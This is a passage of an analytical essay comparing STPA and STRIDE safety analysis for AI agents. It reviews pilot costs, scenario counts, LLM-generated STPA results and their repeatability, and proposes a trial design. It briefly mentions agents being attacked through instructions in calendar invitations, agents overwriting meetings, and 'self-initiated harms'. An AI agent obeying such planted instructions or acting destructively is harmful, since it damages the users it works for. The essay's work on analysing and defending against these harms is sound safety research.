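The most encouraging evidence on cost comes from a pilot at Google, which Falzone and Thomas described in *STPA at Google* (2021). Mylius reports that two engineers worked part-time for five months, using STPA to look for threats to the reliability of a Google service, and found defects that would likely have let Google prevent at least four major incidents if the analysis had come first. In a short talk, *STPA & AI Control* (2025), Mylius is slightly more cautious, saying that the engineers think the results could have prevented the incidents.

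If each engineer spent half the working week on the pilot, the total was five person-months. That would be well worth the effort to avoid four major incidents at a company of Google's size. However, the benefit is a judgment about what would have happened, and people who already know which incidents occurred may find it easier to see defects that could have caused them. The engineers could remove this doubt by recording their list of defects in advance and counting how many later incidents it covers.

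The pilot had no second team using another method, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the report, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The pilot examined the reliability of a conventional service, whose engineers can read the code to see why it behaves as it does. Analysts of an agent would probably need more time for the last step of STPA, because they would have to explain behavior the model learned in training.

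The method's workload also depends on the number of commands. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the example of a system with five components and 20 control actions. Each control action can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe control action can have four types of loss scenario, so the analyst may have to write

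20 × 4 × 4 = 320

loss scenarios. The paper calls this growth exponential, but each new control action adds at most 16 scenarios. The number of control actions can itself grow quickly, though, if components command one another. Five components that each send one command to each of the others have 5 × 4 = 20 control actions. Ten such components have 90, and up to 1,440 loss scenarios. A company whose agents assign tasks to each other could therefore see its analysis grow much faster than its number of agents.

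Mylius replies that analysts don't have to complete every part of the analysis. They can draw the full control structure and then follow only the commands that could lead to the most serious loss, as he did. They can also reuse much of the work for similar products. He estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA well enough for a pilot within a few weeks.

STRIDE seems to take less time to start using, since Shostack guessed that most of Microsoft's threat modelers had at most two hours of recent training. But training is only part of the effort, and training time doesn't show how long a good analysis of an agent takes with either method.

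### Language models as analysts

A language model could fill in a large table in minutes. To test the quality of the results, Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system from the STPA handbook, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They rated 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful.

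The result for loss scenarios is weaker than it looks because 22 of the 50 scenarios concern hazards from systems other than the aircraft brakes being analyzed. The handbook chapter uses examples from several systems, and the researchers gave GPT-4o all of the chapter's hazards, including those of a satellite and a nuclear power plant. One of the 22 describes a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers rated all 22 correct and useful, although the paper defines a scenario as incorrect if it does not pertain to the system or its environment. Counting them as incorrect lowers the score to 27 out of 50, or 54%.

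Several of the published examples also describe a single broken part, such as a wing that fails structurally. An engineer using an older method that starts from component failures would find these too. Leveson and Thomas recommend scenarios that combine several causes, but the reviewers did not score the scenarios on this. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that their case study is small and that GPT-4o may have been trained on the handbook.

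The same paper summarizes earlier studies with less favorable results. Diemert and Weber found fewer than half of a model's outputs correct, and Charalampidou and colleagues found about half correct. Another study found ChatGPT's results unreliable without human intervention. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) kept a person involved and found hazards worth addressing, but did not survey the quality of the results on a large scale. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini perform STPA and FRAM on their own. Both models showed weaknesses, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive.

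GPT-4o scored 78% for unsafe control actions, which is higher than the earlier scores. This could be because GPT-4o is a better model, because it received a picture of the whole system, which an earlier study's model did not, or because different people judged the answers.

These scores all measure precision. An engineer can delete a wrong entry from a model's list, but needs some independent analysis to notice what is missing. A model may therefore be more useful as a second analyst than as the only one. In another test by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, GPT-4o classified 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook as linked or not. It found every link in the handbook and proposed some extra ones. One was between unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation and physical injury to a patient or non-patient, which the handbook does not link but clearly should. Even an experienced analyst's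 list can have gaps, so researchers who use such a list to measure recall need to let participants add to it.

### Whether two analyses agree

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* tests repeatability directly. It describes a program that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. A model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Five models used the program with the same instructions to analyze an automatic emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a landing system for drones.

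GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. The counts could differ this much despite the fixed entries because each model first made its own list of controllers and commands. A developer who used only one model could not tell from its output that another would find four times as many.

Repeated runs of the same model produced much more consistent numbers of unsafe control actions. Four of the models analyzed the three systems again with different random settings. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation of the count was no more than 12% of the average. But runs with similar counts could still have listed entirely different unsafe control actions.

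Comparing content is harder. The program first matched entries by their identifiers, and reported total disagreement when two models had only named the same controller differently. Its designers switched to counting shared words. A third method, comparing meaning, gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of entry. A repeatability score therefore depends heavily on how researchers decide that two entries describe the same problem.

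The number of unsafe control actions found also varies with the description of the system. When the program analyzed its own design, it listed 48 from a 227-word description, 80 from a 490-word version that added detail but no new components, and 60 from a 66-word version. If two teams receive different descriptions of an agent, researchers can't tell whether a difference in their results comes from the method or the descriptions.

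One of the paper's own results also failed to replicate. The tool's designers had used STPA to derive eight principles for such tools, such as logging every call to the model. In an exploratory run, analyses of the program covered all eight only when the model received the fullest set of written principles. In a more controlled run, a model with the full set covered three of the eight, while a model with no written principles covered six. Two more runs suggested that most of the differences between sets of principles were noise. Model choice had a clearer effect. With the full set, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while a weaker pair covered three.

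No practicing safety engineers scored the analyses, so the paper cannot show that a list of 183 unsafe control actions is better than a list of 45. Running all the paper's experiments cost only tens of dollars, but an engineer who spent five minutes on each entry would need about 15 hours to review the longer list and less than four hours to review the shorter one.

There is less evidence about how much results vary between human analysts. Mylius and Schulker each published a single analysis, so their results do not show how much another analyst would have found. In the drone exercise, the attacking and defending teams agreed on the losses and most of the hazards, even though the attackers knew less about the design. But the defenders anticipated only about half of the attacks. This is limited evidence that different analysts will tend to agree more about losses and hazards than about how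 they could happen.

### When the agent changes

A developer may replace an agent's model several times a year, and needs to work out how much of the old analysis still applies. Mylius argues that a control structure makes this easier, because the analyst can see which commands a change affects. If the calendar agent gets a new tool for deleting events, the analyst can add a row to the table of unsafe control actions and examine that row.

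A new model is harder to deal with because the diagram may stay the same. The losses, hazards and unsafe control actions will usually still apply, since they describe what the agent could do with its tools, but the loss scenarios may not. For example, a new model might ignore instructions in invitations but overwrite meetings more often. An analyst using STRIDE has a similar problem, because the listed threats still apply but the team may no longer be able to trust a defense that depends on the model.

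Changes of this kind also limit what trials in other industries can show. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* mentions comparisons between STPA and older methods. Suppose a team using STPA in such a trial finds dangerous interactions in a car's brakes that a team using failure mode and effects analysis misses. That advantage would probably carry over to agents, because they also cause harm through interactions between working parts. But the result would reveal little about STRIDE, which does not start from failing parts. The number of problems each team found would not carry over either, because engineers understand brakes well enough to write a good list of problems to score the teams against, but would struggle to write one for an agent that gets a new model every few months.

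### What a comparison on one agent would need

None of these trials had separate teams apply threat modeling and STPA to the same agent. The ICML workshop paper on a coding agent compared three safety methods but left out threat modeling. A direct comparison would not be very hard, but it would need more people than most of the trials so far.

Researchers would need several teams for each method, because with only one team, a single good analyst could decide the result. The teams would need similar experience, the same description of the agent and the same number of hours, including training. Another group should use both methods in the same number of hours, because with extra time it might find more problems only by working longer.

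The researchers would then have to judge the lists without knowing who wrote them. Someone would first have to rewrite the entries in neutral language, since a phrase like "unsafe control action" reveals which method was used. The researchers should score attacks, unintended errors and self-initiated harms separately. If STRIDE teams found most of the attacks and STPA teams found most of the errors, a single total could make the methods look interchangeable.

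Recall remains difficult to measure because nobody knows how many problems the agent has. One option is to use an agent that has already been in service and has a record of incidents that the teams have not seen. Another is to estimate the total from the overlap between two lists. Suppose a STRIDE team finds 24 real problems, an STPA team finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The STPA team found half of the STRIDE team's problems. If it also found half of all the problems, the total is

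24 × 30 / 12 = 60

The two teams together found 42 problems, so about 18 would remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that each team is no more or less likely to find a problem that the other found. It will be too low if some problems are obvious to everyone, because the overlap will be large, and too high if the methods direct analysts to different parts of the agent, because the overlap will be small.

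Long lists are useful only if they lead to a safer agent, so the researchers could build a version of the agent with each team's recommended fixes, then have people attack it and use it for ordinary work. They would count the harms of each kind, the tasks the agent could no longer complete, and the times it interrupted its user. They could then replace the model and repeat the tests to find out which fixes still worked.

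A company could start with the smaller pilot Mylius proposes, in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat model, compare their results with the risks the company has already identified, and record the cost. This would show whether STPA finds anything new. But threat modelers might also find new problems if they had more time, so the company would have to give them the same number of extra hours to learn whether the new findings came from STPA or from the added time.
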